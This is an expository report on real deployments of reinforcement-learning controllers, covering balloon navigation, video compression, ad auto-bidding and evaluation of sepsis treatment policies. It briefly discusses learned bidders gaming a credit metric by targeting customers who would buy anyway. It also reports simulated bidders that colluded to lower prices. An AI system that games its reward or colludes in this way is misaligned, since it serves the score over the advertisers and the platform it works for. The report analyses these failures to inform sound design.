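Yokogawa's accounts differ on how well the policy coped with changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement lists continued use of the same model after maintenance and modifications as a benefit, but the later account describes a new, more stable version that began work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Either way, more than four years of operation is good evidence that the controller is reliable at this narrow task. It is weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate, since engineers had months of live data to correct what the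 simulator got wrong.

Yokogawa (2025) describes a larger use of the same algorithm at an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases. They also trained on a simulator and work within the plant's existing safety system. Yokogawa reports initial reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in electricity use. It was still evaluating the system when it announced these figures and did not describe the baseline.

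### Balloons and uncertain winds

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could only rise or sink, so it steered by moving to heights where the wind blew the right way. Its navigation program had wind measurements only from places the balloon had flown, and relied on imperfect forecasts elsewhere.

*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon and Google trained a policy on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. The aim was to keep the balloon within 50 km of a chosen point. The reward halved with every 100 km the balloon strayed, according to *How to Drive a Balloon*. A separate safety layer limited what the policy could do.

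Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020) reports that the researchers added random noise to the simulated winds to deal with errors in them. The policy therefore trained on many versions of the same weather, and a trick that worked only because of a mistake in one version would have failed in the others. The noise covers only the kinds of error it imitates, so it would not have protected against a fault in the simulated battery, for example.

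The first real test, over Peru in July 2019, compared one balloon under the learned policy with a nearby one under Loon's existing program. The learned policy kept its balloon closer to the target throughout, though a comparison of two balloons is weak evidence. A larger test over the Pacific lasted 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, in an area where the existing program was known to work very well. The learned policy stayed in range 7% more often and used less power. The existing program tended to move quickly toward the target, overshoot and turn back, while the learned policy drifted slowly within range.

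Loon then made the learned policy part of its normal operations. It no longer runs, because Loon closed in 2021.

### Video compression, where the trials are real

When the process being controlled is software, a policy can train on the real process instead of a simulation. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) used MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that had earlier mastered chess and Go, to train a policy on VP9, a widely used program for compressing video. For each frame, the policy chose a number from 0 to 255 that set how coarsely to compress it. Lower numbers give a better picture but use more data, and the whole video had to stay within a target bitrate (the amount of data per second).

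The policy trained by compressing real videos with the real compression program, so its scores contained no simulation error. MuZero learned a model of the compressor to plan ahead, but the reward always came from the finished video. Mandhane and colleagues could also compress the same video repeatedly, whereas operators of a cooling plant cannot repeat the same hot afternoon.

The reward was designed to avoid having to choose how heavily to penalize exceeding the target. It was 1 if the policy beat its own past average on the same video and −1 if it did worse. The comparison was based first on how far the video exceeded its target, and on picture quality only if neither the new attempt nor the past average exceeded it. For example, if past attempts met the target on average, a new attempt that also meets it with a better picture receives 1, while one that exceeds it receives −1 even if its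 picture is far better.

On new videos, the finished policy exceeded the target in 16% of cases, compared with 64% for VP9's standard method. It exceeded the target by more than 5% in about 2% of cases, compared with 6% for the standard method.

Mandhane and colleagues tested the policy on 3,062 five-second, low-resolution clips. On average, it needed 6.28% fewer bits than the standard method to reach the same picture quality as measured by PSNR, the measure used in the reward. PSNR depends on the average squared difference between the original and compressed pixels. With SSIM and VMAF, two measures designed to match human perception more closely, the savings were 5.11% and 1.88%, so viewers may not notice much of the gain on PSNR.

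DeepMind later reported an average bitrate reduction of 4% after launching the system on part of YouTube's live traffic, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind details AI work with YouTube on video compression and AutoChapters* (2022). This is about a third less than the offline gain, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The offline test used short clips, one resolution, a narrow range of bitrates and a public version of VP9 as its baseline. The live figure covers a large and varied set of videos, and DeepMind did not say which measure of quality it held constant or exactly which method it compared against. If the measure was closer to VMAF, 4% would be better than the offline result for VMAF. By 2023, DeepMind had extended the work to decisions about how to group frames (Google DeepMind, 2023).

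### Restocking warehouses

Alibaba's replenishment policy is in routine use on a much larger scale. It decides how much stock to reorder for over a million product-warehouse pairs.

Restocking suits this kind of training better than most physical processes. A warehouse's order has little effect on what customers want, so a retailer can replay past demand and calculate how a different ordering rule would have performed. The main source of error is products that sold out, because sales records show how many units customers bought but not how many more they would have bought if the product had stayed in stock. A policy trained on those records without a correction will underestimate demand for the most popular products and order too few of them.

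## Small experiments on live traffic in advertising auctions

This report includes bidding for advertising space, although it isn't a physical process, because a bidder's reward is also a measured outcome, such as the purchases that follow its ads, and because several companies have published details of how they deployed learned bidders. A bidding mistake wastes money but doesn't cause physical damage, and a large platform runs enough auctions in a week to detect a gain of less than 0.2%.

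### How an automated bidder spends a budget

When someone opens a web page or an app, the platform auctions each space where an ad could appear. The winner gets an impression, which is one showing of an ad to one person. In a second-price auction, a common format, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. No advertiser can judge thousands of auctions a second, so advertisers give the platform a budget and a period in which to spend it, and a program called an automated bidder chooses the bids. The program is designed to win as much value as possible, measured in purchases or clicks, without exceeding the budget.

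Under standard assumptions, the best bid is the impression's predicted value times a single multiplier. Suppose a sale is worth $50 to the advertiser and the platform predicts a 2% chance that a person will buy after seeing the ad. The impression is worth $1, and with a multiplier of 0.8 the bidder offers 80 cents. If the multiplier is too high, the budget runs out by noon and the bidder misses cheaper impressions in the evening. If it is too low, some of the budget goes unspent. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) lists LinkedIn, Yahoo and Alibaba among the companies that use feedback controllers such as PID to adjust this kind of multiplier.

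The budget is an action constraint, because the program can stop bidding when the money runs out. A limit on the average cost of a click or a sale is an outcome constraint, because whether the program meets it depends on rival bids and on what people do after they see the ad.

### Meta's bounded noise

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that tunes the numbers in Meta's existing bidding formula. Every minute, the formula sets one bid level based on a few facts about the campaign, such as the share of the budget already spent. The platform then scales that level by the predicted purchase rate in each auction. The learner's reward was the value of the auctions won. Training also required neural networks, but Meta discarded them afterwards, so the live program was still a formula that engineers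 could read.

Records of the formula's own bids could not show what higher or lower bids would have won. The team therefore added random noise to the live bids:

bid = formula's bid × (1 + *ε*)

Here *ε* has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the program clips it to between −0.5 and 0.5. If the formula's bid is $2, about two-thirds of the noisy bids fall between $1.90 and $2.10, and none can fall below $1 or rise above $3. The clipping limits are ten standard deviations from the mean, so they almost never have any effect. The noise is proportional to the bid because bids vary widely in size, and a fixed change of 10 cents would be twice the size of a 5-cent bid but only 0.5% of a $20 bid.

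The noise lowered performance by about 0.5% on a small share of traffic for two weeks, which was close to the most the team would accept. It produced records of 1.2 billion decisions from about 200,000 campaigns. If the noise affected 5% of traffic, for example, it lowered total performance by 0.025% for 14 days. The later gain of about 0.17% on all traffic would make up for that loss in roughly two days.

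Korenkevych and colleagues considered it unsafe to run a poorly trained bidder on even a small fraction of traffic. At Meta's scale, they write, a slightly worse policy can lose millions of dollars within hours and leave advertisers dissatisfied. Adding noise to a trusted formula's bids is less risky, because engineers know the size of the noise and the high and low bids roughly balance. A half-trained policy may bid too high in every auction, and engineers can't tell beforehand by how much.

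*Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2022), by researchers at Alibaba, describes a policy that learned by bidding in the real advertising system, because a simulator built from past records differs from the market it imitates. To limit losses, the researchers designed an exploration policy with a theoretical lower bound on its safety. The bound relies on their proof that, in their model of bidding, a small change in a bid can change the total value won only by a limited amount.

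### A penalty on untried bids

Meta's team trained offline with a version of conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the records. While the value network learns to fit the records, training also tries to keep this penalty small:

penalty = *α* × [ln Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the behaviour policy's bids]

The sum covers a sample of possible bids, and its logarithm is close to the highest estimate among them. Suppose the network estimates a value of 10 for each of three familiar bids, $1.90, $2.00 and $2.10, and a value of 14 for an untried bid of $2.90. The bracket is then 14.05 − 10 = 4.05. If the estimate for $2.90 falls to 10, the bracket shrinks to 1.39. Training can lower that estimate without worsening the network's fit to the records, because none of them includes a $2.90 bid, whereas lowering the other three estimates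 would worsen the fit.

Unlike BCOOLER's safety margin, this penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between networks. It still lowers the estimated value of untried bids that are better. Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that their method is reliable only while the new policy stays fairly close to the old one.

The team could not tell from the records how large to make *α* or how long to train, and it had few opportunities for live tests, so it settled both questions in an in-house simulator, with 1,000 trial runs for each version of the policy. Performance swung abruptly during training when *α* was very small, and the policy barely changed when *α* was 1.0. With *α* at 0.1, the policy stayed more than 0.5% better than the original formula after 400,000 training steps. The team then trained on the real records with that value. An error in the simulator could have led to a poor choice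 of *α*, but the policy could not have learned behavior that works only in simulation.

Meta tested the result twice, for a week and about 50 billion impressions each time. Before launch, the new settings beat the old ones by 0.17% on Meta's performance metric, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.30%. After launch, the team put some traffic back on the old settings, and the new ones were ahead by 0.16% (0.03% to 0.27%). Revenue also rose. The two tests are good evidence of a very small improvement in the metric, which is a proxy for the value of the impressions. Rawat attributes the small size of the gain to the quality of the starting formula.

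### From ten ads to a thousand at Alibaba

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) reported much larger gains for Alibaba's search ad bidder. Every hour, the policy chose one of 100 values for a multiplier, and the platform multiplied it by the predicted purchase rate to get each bid. The reward was the value of the purchases, and the team compared bidders by purchases per unit of spending. The baseline was a fixed price for each search keyword, which was probably easier to beat than Meta's tuned formula.

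The team chose hourly steps because conditions in individual auctions varied too much from day to day. In simulation, a learner that modelled individual auctions beat the baseline by 250% on the day it had trained on, but did 10% worse than the baseline on another. The hourly learner's gain fell only from 120% to 99%.

Alibaba's system trained on 200 billion simulated auctions before it set live bids, although Rawat describes it as learning online. The simulator used complete auction logs, so it could calculate who would have won at a different bid. It could not determine from the logs whether a different viewer would have bought the product, so it relied partly on predicted purchase rates.

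The first live test covered ten ads that shared no keywords. Purchases per unit of spending rose by an average of 35%, about a third of the simulated gain. Results for individual ads ranged from a 10% loss to a 65% gain. Their unweighted average is 29%, so the published average is presumably weighted. A one-day test of the same method on a thousand ads produced a 6% gain.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that competition between the ads explains the difference. For example, suppose ten advertisers with equal budgets share 1,000 impressions a day and win 100 each. One of them gets a learned bidder, which saves money for the hours when impressions are cheap and wins 130. The other nine now win about 97 each. A test on that one advertiser shows a gain of 30% over its earlier result, or 34% compared with the other nine during the test. If all ten then save their money for the cheap hours, prices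 in those hours rise. There are still only 1,000 impressions, so the average advertiser wins 100 again.

Part of the gain can remain when everyone adopts the better bidder, because more impressions may go to the advertisers whose products are most likely to sell. This may explain Alibaba's 6% gain. But the two tests used different sets of ads, and Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, so competition may not have caused the whole drop.

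In another version, each ad's learner was rewarded for its own ad's purchases plus the total purchases for all the ads. If it took an impression that would have produced more sales for another ad, the shared part of its reward was lower. With this change, the gain across the thousand ads was 13%.

### Keeping test groups apart

Interference also affects ordinary comparisons between two groups of campaigns. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) gives the example of a bidder that already spends every campaign's full budget. Engineers give half the campaigns a more aggressive bidder, which wins auctions the other half would have won. The aggressive bidder then appears better at spending budgets, although the old one spent them in full before the test.

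The usual remedy is a budget-split test. Engineers divide the users into two groups and give every campaign a separate budget in each, which creates two parallel markets with the same advertisers. *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) treats this design as the gold standard but notes that companies can run only a few such tests. Separate budgets are not enough if the old and new bidders still compete in the same auctions. *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (2016) simulated that arrangement and found severe bias whether or not the budgets were separate.

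Korenkevych and colleagues do not say whether Meta's tests gave the groups separate budgets and auctions. The two results match closely, but both could be too high if the old and new settings competed for the same impressions in both tests.

### Sales credited and sales caused

Even a perfectly separated test can measure the wrong thing, because some people who buy a product after seeing an ad would have bought it anyway. To know how many sales an ad caused, an advertiser has to compare people who could see it with similar people who could not. Most advertisers use a simpler rule called last-click credit, which assigns the whole sale to the platform whose ad the buyer interacted with most recently. *Beyond Last-Click* (2025) calls this rule the industry default and shows that it gives platforms a reason to misreport their data.

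*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2015) gives a numerical example, scaled up here to two groups of 1,000 people. The advertiser pays $100 for each credited sale.

| | Loyal customers | Persuadable customers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers without the ad | 30 | 1 |
| Buyers with the ad | 40 | 20 |
| Sales credited to the ad | 40 | 20 |
| Sales the ad caused | 10 | 19 |
| Total sales from both groups if only this one sees the ad | 41 | 50 |

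A standard bidder multiplies the purchase rate by $100, so it offers $4 for each loyal customer and $2 for each persuadable one. If rivals bid $3.50 for everyone, it wins only the loyal customers. It gets twice as much credit as it would for winning the persuadable customers instead, but the advertiser makes nine fewer sales.

Xu and colleagues tested bidding based on the predicted increase in purchases due to an ad on live campaigns at Yahoo. They randomly split users into three equal groups. Yahoo never bid for the first group, used a standard bidder based on the predicted purchase rate for the second, and used a bidder based on the predicted increase for the third. The number of sales or other actions caused by ads in the second or third group is that group's total minus the first group's total.

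| Advertiser | Actions credited to each bidder | Caused by the standard bidder | Caused by the effect-based bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 184 |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 157 |
| 3 | 240 | 39 | 71 |
| 4 | 200 | 124 | 579 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 |

The effect-based bidder did better for all five advertisers, although the differences for advertiser 3 are small enough to be chance. Both bidders earned the same credit, so a comparison based only on credited actions would have missed this improvement. Credit was sometimes lower than the true effect, perhaps because other companies' ads received it. The effect-based bidder also spent 1% to 38% more on impressions to earn the same credit. Yahoo's income depended on credited actions, so it made less money with this bidder even though the bidder served advertisers better.

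More recent experiments also found large gaps. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of new users that TikTok's records credited to paid ads with the number the ads brought in according to randomized tests. In the eight comparisons it reports in detail, the records credited 279 to 434 new users to ads for every 100 the ads brought in, which is 179% to 334% too many.

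Better analysis of ordinary records does not close the gap between their estimates and experimental results. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, compared 663 randomized experiments at Facebook with two statistical methods that used more than 5,000 facts about each user. The median campaign raised purchases and similar final outcomes by 5% in the experiments, but the better method estimated a median of 24%. Estimates were worse for campaigns aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before, many of whom would have bought anyway.

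TikTok used occasional experiments to correct its daily credit figures. After its teams began setting budgets with the corrected numbers, the share of credited users whom the ads had not brought in fell by about 15 percentage points. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

### Is it gaming to seek out people who would buy anyway?

Whether this counts as metric gaming under the approval test depends on whose approval matters. An advertiser would object on learning that 30 of the 40 credited sales would have happened without the ad. The platform might not object, because it earns money from all 40. Since advertisers buy ads to sell more, a bidder that raises its score by moving toward loyal customers fits the definition of gaming.

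The standard bidder in Xu and colleagues' example is arguably not gaming anything, because it didn't learn its behaviour. Its designers programmed it to bid in proportion to the purchase rate, so it would favour loyal customers even without reinforcement learning. The problem comes from the choice of reward, but a learned bidder could make it worse by finding more ways to collect credit.

Meta's and Alibaba's learners have limited ability to direct ads to people who would have bought anyway. Each learner sets one number for a minute or an hour, and the platform scales it by the predicted purchase rate, so the learner doesn't choose individual people. It could still shift spending toward the evening, for example, if regular customers tend to place their planned orders then. Both companies' live tests compared one bidder with another, and neither reported a group that saw no ads, so the tests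 can't show how much of either gain came from sales the ads caused.

### Bidders deployed since 2025

Zhou and colleagues describe a bidder at Pinterest that keeps the learner even further from individual bids. Once a day, the learner adjusts two constants in each campaign's existing PID controller, which still adjusts the bids every few seconds. The learner can leave each constant alone or raise or lower it by a fixed fraction, such as 20%, which gives nine possible actions. Zhou and colleagues chose this design because a neural network that sets bids directly can badly overspend or underspend, and engineers may struggle to work out why.

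Pinterest explores by choosing actions at random, using a reserved part of each campaign's budget and a separate set of users, so a bad choice can't use up the main budget. The learner estimates two results for each action, the share of the budget spent and the cost per click, both relative to the existing controller. A hand-written schedule gives cost more weight early in a campaign and, in the last week, shifts weight toward spending the remaining money. The learner's horizon is only one day, so the schedule replaces the long-term planning that reinforcement learning would normally provide.

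In a seven-day live test, cost per click fell by 0.25% and revenue stayed about the same. The fall estimated from logged data was about 3% on every day of a campaign except the last. For campaigns that ended during the test, cost per click rose by 0.18% and revenue by 0.43%, the trade-off the schedule was designed to make. Pinterest then launched the system and kept a small share of traffic on the old settings for two months. Cost per click was 0.7–1% lower under the new system, but the comparison group was too small for a statistical test.

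E-commerce companies have given learned models more direct control over bids and report larger gains. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports 3% more sales by value than an earlier learned bidder in live tests on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Total costs were within 2% of the comparison bidders' costs. *Expert-Guided Diffusion Planner for Auto-Bidding* (2025) reports 11% more purchases or other target actions in a week-long test that split both budgets and traffic. The test covered a selected batch of campaigns, so the gain might shrink in wider use, as Alibaba's gain did.

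*PRO-Bid* (2026) deals with advertisers who set a maximum cost per click or a minimum return as well as a budget. Its model tracks the remaining budget and how far the campaign is from its limits. In a seven-day test on a large e-commerce platform, the rate at which campaigns met their limits rose by 6.18%, so at least about 6% of campaigns must have been missing them before.

The clearest failure on record comes from simulation. *PlatformBid* (2026), a test environment for automated bidders, describes bidders that collectively lowered their bids to cut costs, especially when rewards were rare. If every bidder offers less, the same advertisers can win the same impressions for less money, which reduces the platform's revenue. *PlatformBid* added a floor price, below which no bid can win.

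Alibaba's live figures suggest that its shared reward did not encourage the same behaviour, although it could in principle, since every learner benefits when the others do well. With the shared reward, the cost of a click fell by only 0.7%, while the share of clicks that led to a purchase rose by 12.6%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from clicks that were more likely to end in a purchase, though the ads may not have caused those purchases.

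## Judging a sepsis treatment policy from past records

Unlike an advertising platform, a hospital can't test an unproven policy on a small share of its patients without a formal trial, so researchers first use past records to estimate how well the policy would have worked. They have studied this problem more for sepsis than for any other condition.

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection can make blood pressure drop so low that organs fail. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, but excess fluid can damage them too, and very high pressure can cause bleeding or a stroke. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) write in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that, despite decades of research, doctors' practice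 varies widely and the best treatment is unclear.

### The AI Clinician

Matthieu Komorowski's team at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018. It learned from the records of 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. The team divided each record into 4-hour steps and grouped similar patient measurements into 750 states. At each step, the policy recommends one of 25 treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not.

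The 2018 paper reported that the policy's estimated value was higher than the doctors'. It also reported that, in a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations. Both results came from records of patients whom doctors had treated without the policy's advice.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) calls the original version a proof of concept that was not meant for real use as it stood. Imperial College registered a study of the system as NCT05287477, and Nagendran and colleagues described a prospective evaluation as ongoing in November 2023. No published evidence yet shows that the system's advice improves survival. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare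 studies of offline learning from 2016 to 2026 and found that only three had tested a policy prospectively on people, none of them for sepsis.

### Estimating results from other people's decisions

The main method of off-policy evaluation gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Suppose 100 patients are in the same state, and doctors give 20 of them a high dose and 80 a low one. The new policy would give everyone the high dose. Only the 20 high-dose patients show how well that works, so each counts as five patients. If 15 of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 5 × 15 ÷ 100 = 75%.

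With several steps, the probability of a patient's whole history is a product of two kinds of factors. Some give the chance of each treatment in the patient's current state, and the others give the chance of each next state after that treatment. The second kind depends on the patient's body and not on who chose the dose. These factors therefore cancel when the history's probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. What remains is the importance weight:

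*w* = [*π*(*a*₁|*s*₁) ÷ *β*(*a*₁|*s*₁)] × … × [*π*(*a*ₙ|*s*ₙ) ÷ *β*(*a*ₙ|*s*ₙ)]

Here *π*(*a*|*s*) is the chance that the new policy chooses treatment *a* in state *s*, and *β*(*a*|*s*) is the same chance for the behaviour policy, in this case the doctors. The estimated value of the new policy over *N* patients is

*V* = (*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*R*ₙ) ÷ *N*

where *R* is each patient's total reward and the sum covers all *N* patients. With enough data and correct probabilities, this gives the right answer on average.

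This method needs records from many patients. A policy that assigns one treatment to each state has a *π* of either one or zero, so a single mismatched step reduces a patient's weight to zero. If doctors match the policy with probability one half at each of ten steps, only one history in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches throughout, and the estimate depends on only about 10 of 10,000 patients. If 8 of those 10 survive, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate runs from 44% to 97%.

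The formula can also produce survival rates above 100%. If 12 patients happened to match and all survived, the estimate would be 12 × 1,024 ÷ 10,000 = 123%. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of *N*, but it introduces some bias and still relies on the same few patients.

Real sepsis records have the same problem as the example. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained a similar policy on the same database, with 750 states and 25 treatments. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each state matched only 167 patients.

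A policy of never treating anyone scored highest under one version of weighted importance sampling. The patients whose records matched this policy had received neither drug, mostly because they were less ill. Weighting could correct for this only if the records included enough severely ill patients who went untreated, but doctors rarely leave such patients untreated.

Researchers can avoid the shortage of matching patients by learning a model of how patients respond and calculating the policy's value from it, but the model has errors of its own. In Gottesman and colleagues' scoring, survival was worth 100 and death −100, discounted for each step of the stay. A value of about 50 already meant that nobody died. The model gave the learned policy a value of about 70, which would have required no deaths and stays about half as long. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors when the researchers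 used an estimator that combined the model with the weights, but not when they used the weights alone.

Researchers also have to estimate *β*, because hospitals don't record the probability that a doctor would have chosen a different dose. Meta knew the probability of each noisy bid because it had generated the noise.

### When the sickest patients get the most treatment

Importance weighting assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A confounder is a factor that influenced both, and a hidden one is missing from the records. In this invented example, the confounder is the severity of the illness:

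| | Low dose: patients | Low dose: deaths | High dose: patients | High dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 360 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) |

The high dose reduces deaths in both groups, but patients who received it died more than twice as often because most of them were severely ill. If the records include severity, weighting corrects the comparison. To evaluate a policy that gives everyone the high dose, each severely ill high-dose patient gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11, and each mildly ill one gets 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. Estimated mortality is (1.11 × 360 + 10 × 5) ÷ 2,000 = 22.5%, compared with 30% if everyone gets the low dose. If the records omit severity, every weight is 2, and the estimates become 36.5% for the high dose and 14% for the low one, so a learning algorithm would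 wrongly rate the high dose as more dangerous.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that data with merged patient histories can guarantee the right value only if all the histories in each merged group have the same weight for a given action. In the example, the weights are 1.11 and 10, so once the two groups are merged, no number of records is enough to determine the policy's value.

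The AI Clinician merges patients this way when it sorts them into 750 states. To test how much the grouping matters, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%.

The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the records held almost no examples of such patients being left untreated, the data gave little evidence against doing so, and the program rated it above treatments with known bad results. Policies trained on faulty simulators have the same flaw.

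Gottesman and colleagues' results also weaken the 2018 paper's finding that patients whose doses matched the recommendations died least often. They plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses, and found that mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But the plots had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Severely ill patients receive large doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will seem to disagree most with the treatment of patients who die.

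Doctors may stop a vasopressor because the patient has recovered or because the patient is dying and will now receive only comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the records have no label to distinguish the two. Across studies, doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from between 0% and 84% of the patients who died in intensive care. Without that label, a program that imitates doctors might learn to withdraw the drug from patients who could be saved. A program that learns from outcomes might instead overrate the drug, because so many patients die after doctors stop it.

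The stroke study *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) trained policies for drugs that prevent blood clots on a registry of 129,000 patients. Importance weighting was unusable because the effective sample size was 0.21%, so the researchers used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network on the records to predict a policy's total reward. It found a small, barely significant improvement over the doctors (*p* = 0.048). When the researchers added an intermediate reward, the improvement became highly significant (*p* = 0.0002). They warn that a reader following standard practice could take this as strong evidence for the policy, even though the reward itself may be confounded. Value estimates taken directly from the policy's own network were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

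### What happens inside a four-hour step

Doctors treating sepsis may respond to a falling blood pressure within minutes, but the AI Clinician's records are summarized in four-hour steps. Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that such long steps could miss rapid changes. Most later work on sepsis still used four-hour steps, as shown by a list of 13 studies in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025).

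Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 for an hour, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure stays at 70 for the next three hours. If the record pairs the four-hour average, 65, with the dose from the same four hours, the doctor seems to have treated a patient whose pressure was 65. The dangerously low reading is lost, and the state that supposedly prompted the drug already includes the drug's effect. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines this misalignment and recommends pairing each treatment with measurements from the previous step.

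Frost and colleagues found that this correction causes another error. They searched the insulin infusion records of 12,238 intensive-care patients for glucose readings that led to a change of dose. Staff increased the insulin a median of 14 minutes after a high reading, so both events usually fell within the same step. The shifted records then pair the new dose with the previous step's glucose, and the high reading appears to result from the dose. This reversed cause and effect in more than 70% of cases even with one-hour steps, and in a larger share with longer steps.

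Frost and colleagues measured the harm in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal tests. They let the time between decisions vary from 10 minutes to two hours, generated records with a competent but imperfect policy, and trained three kinds of learner on those records. Two were designed to improve on the original policy, and they did so when the records kept their natural timing. When the records were averaged over four hours, all three learners did worse than the original policy, and scores were up to 60% lower than with natural timing.

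Evaluation on the averaged records did not reveal the failure, because fitted Q-evaluation predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the learners achieved in the simulator. With natural timing, its predictions were fairly accurate. The size of the effect may differ in a hospital, since the simulated decision times were random, while doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. But 43 of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review had resampled their data into regular steps, and 45 relied entirely on retrospective evaluation.

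Shorter steps are a partial remedy. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same sepsis patients. Results depended on how they trained the policies, but one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable performance overall. However, they had to judge the policies by weighted importance sampling, which becomes less reliable as steps get shorter because each step adds another factor to the weight. An 80-hour record has 20 four-hour steps but 80 one-hour steps. They capped the weights to limit this problem.

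Frost and colleagues would instead keep the original times and have the learner account for the gaps between them. The value of an action is the reward collected until the next decision plus *γ*^Δ*t* times the value of the situation then. Δ*t* is the time between the two decisions, and *γ*, slightly below one, discounts later rewards. A two-hour wait is therefore discounted as two hours rather than as one standard step.

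### The defenders' replies and the proposed repairs

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered Jeter and colleagues with further details of their method. They attributed part of the need for explanation to the distance between the fields of intensive care and machine learning. Komorowski and two of the AI Clinician's other designers were also among Gottesman's co-authors, so their position on evaluation is closer to the critics' than it might appear from the exchange.

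In that paper, Gottesman and colleagues also give the best argument for continuing to use past records. They compare ignoring the records to telling a doctor to learn only from personal experience and never from colleagues. They propose using the records to find which of the treatments doctors already give work best, and limiting policies to small changes from current practice. They don't expect the records to reveal an excellent treatment that no doctor has tried.

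Small changes are also much easier to evaluate. If doctors match a policy 90% of the time instead of half the time, about 3,490 of 10,000 histories will match it at all ten steps, instead of about 10. But such a policy can't improve much on what doctors do.

Another repair is to let the policy recommend more than one treatment. For evaluation, Sun and Tang assume that doctors follow the policy's first choice 90% of the time and otherwise choose as they did in the records. A mismatched step then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of zero. They also report the effective sample size:

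ESS = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Four patients with equal weights give an ESS of 4. If one patient has a weight of 10 and the other three have weights of 1, the ESS is 169 ÷ 103, or about 1.6, because one patient dominates the estimate. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients and ten steps, this softer policy raises the expected ESS from about 10 to about 27, still far too low to detect a realistic change in mortality.

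*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies similar ideas to language models. Its policy chooses a treatment by balancing imitation of doctors against estimated value, and it assigns each option an explicit probability so that researchers can calculate the weights. The program writes its explanation after choosing, so the explanation can't influence the treatment. These methods make estimates less erratic, but they can't supply information that the hospital never recorded.

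### Four decisions that doctors would call dangerous

The AI Clinician's designers later tested it in a way that avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require estimating what would have happened to the patients. Festor and colleagues defined four hazardous decisions from expert opinion and earlier research, then counted how often doctors made them and how often the policy recommended them in the same recorded situations.

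| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times doctors faced the condition | How often they made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
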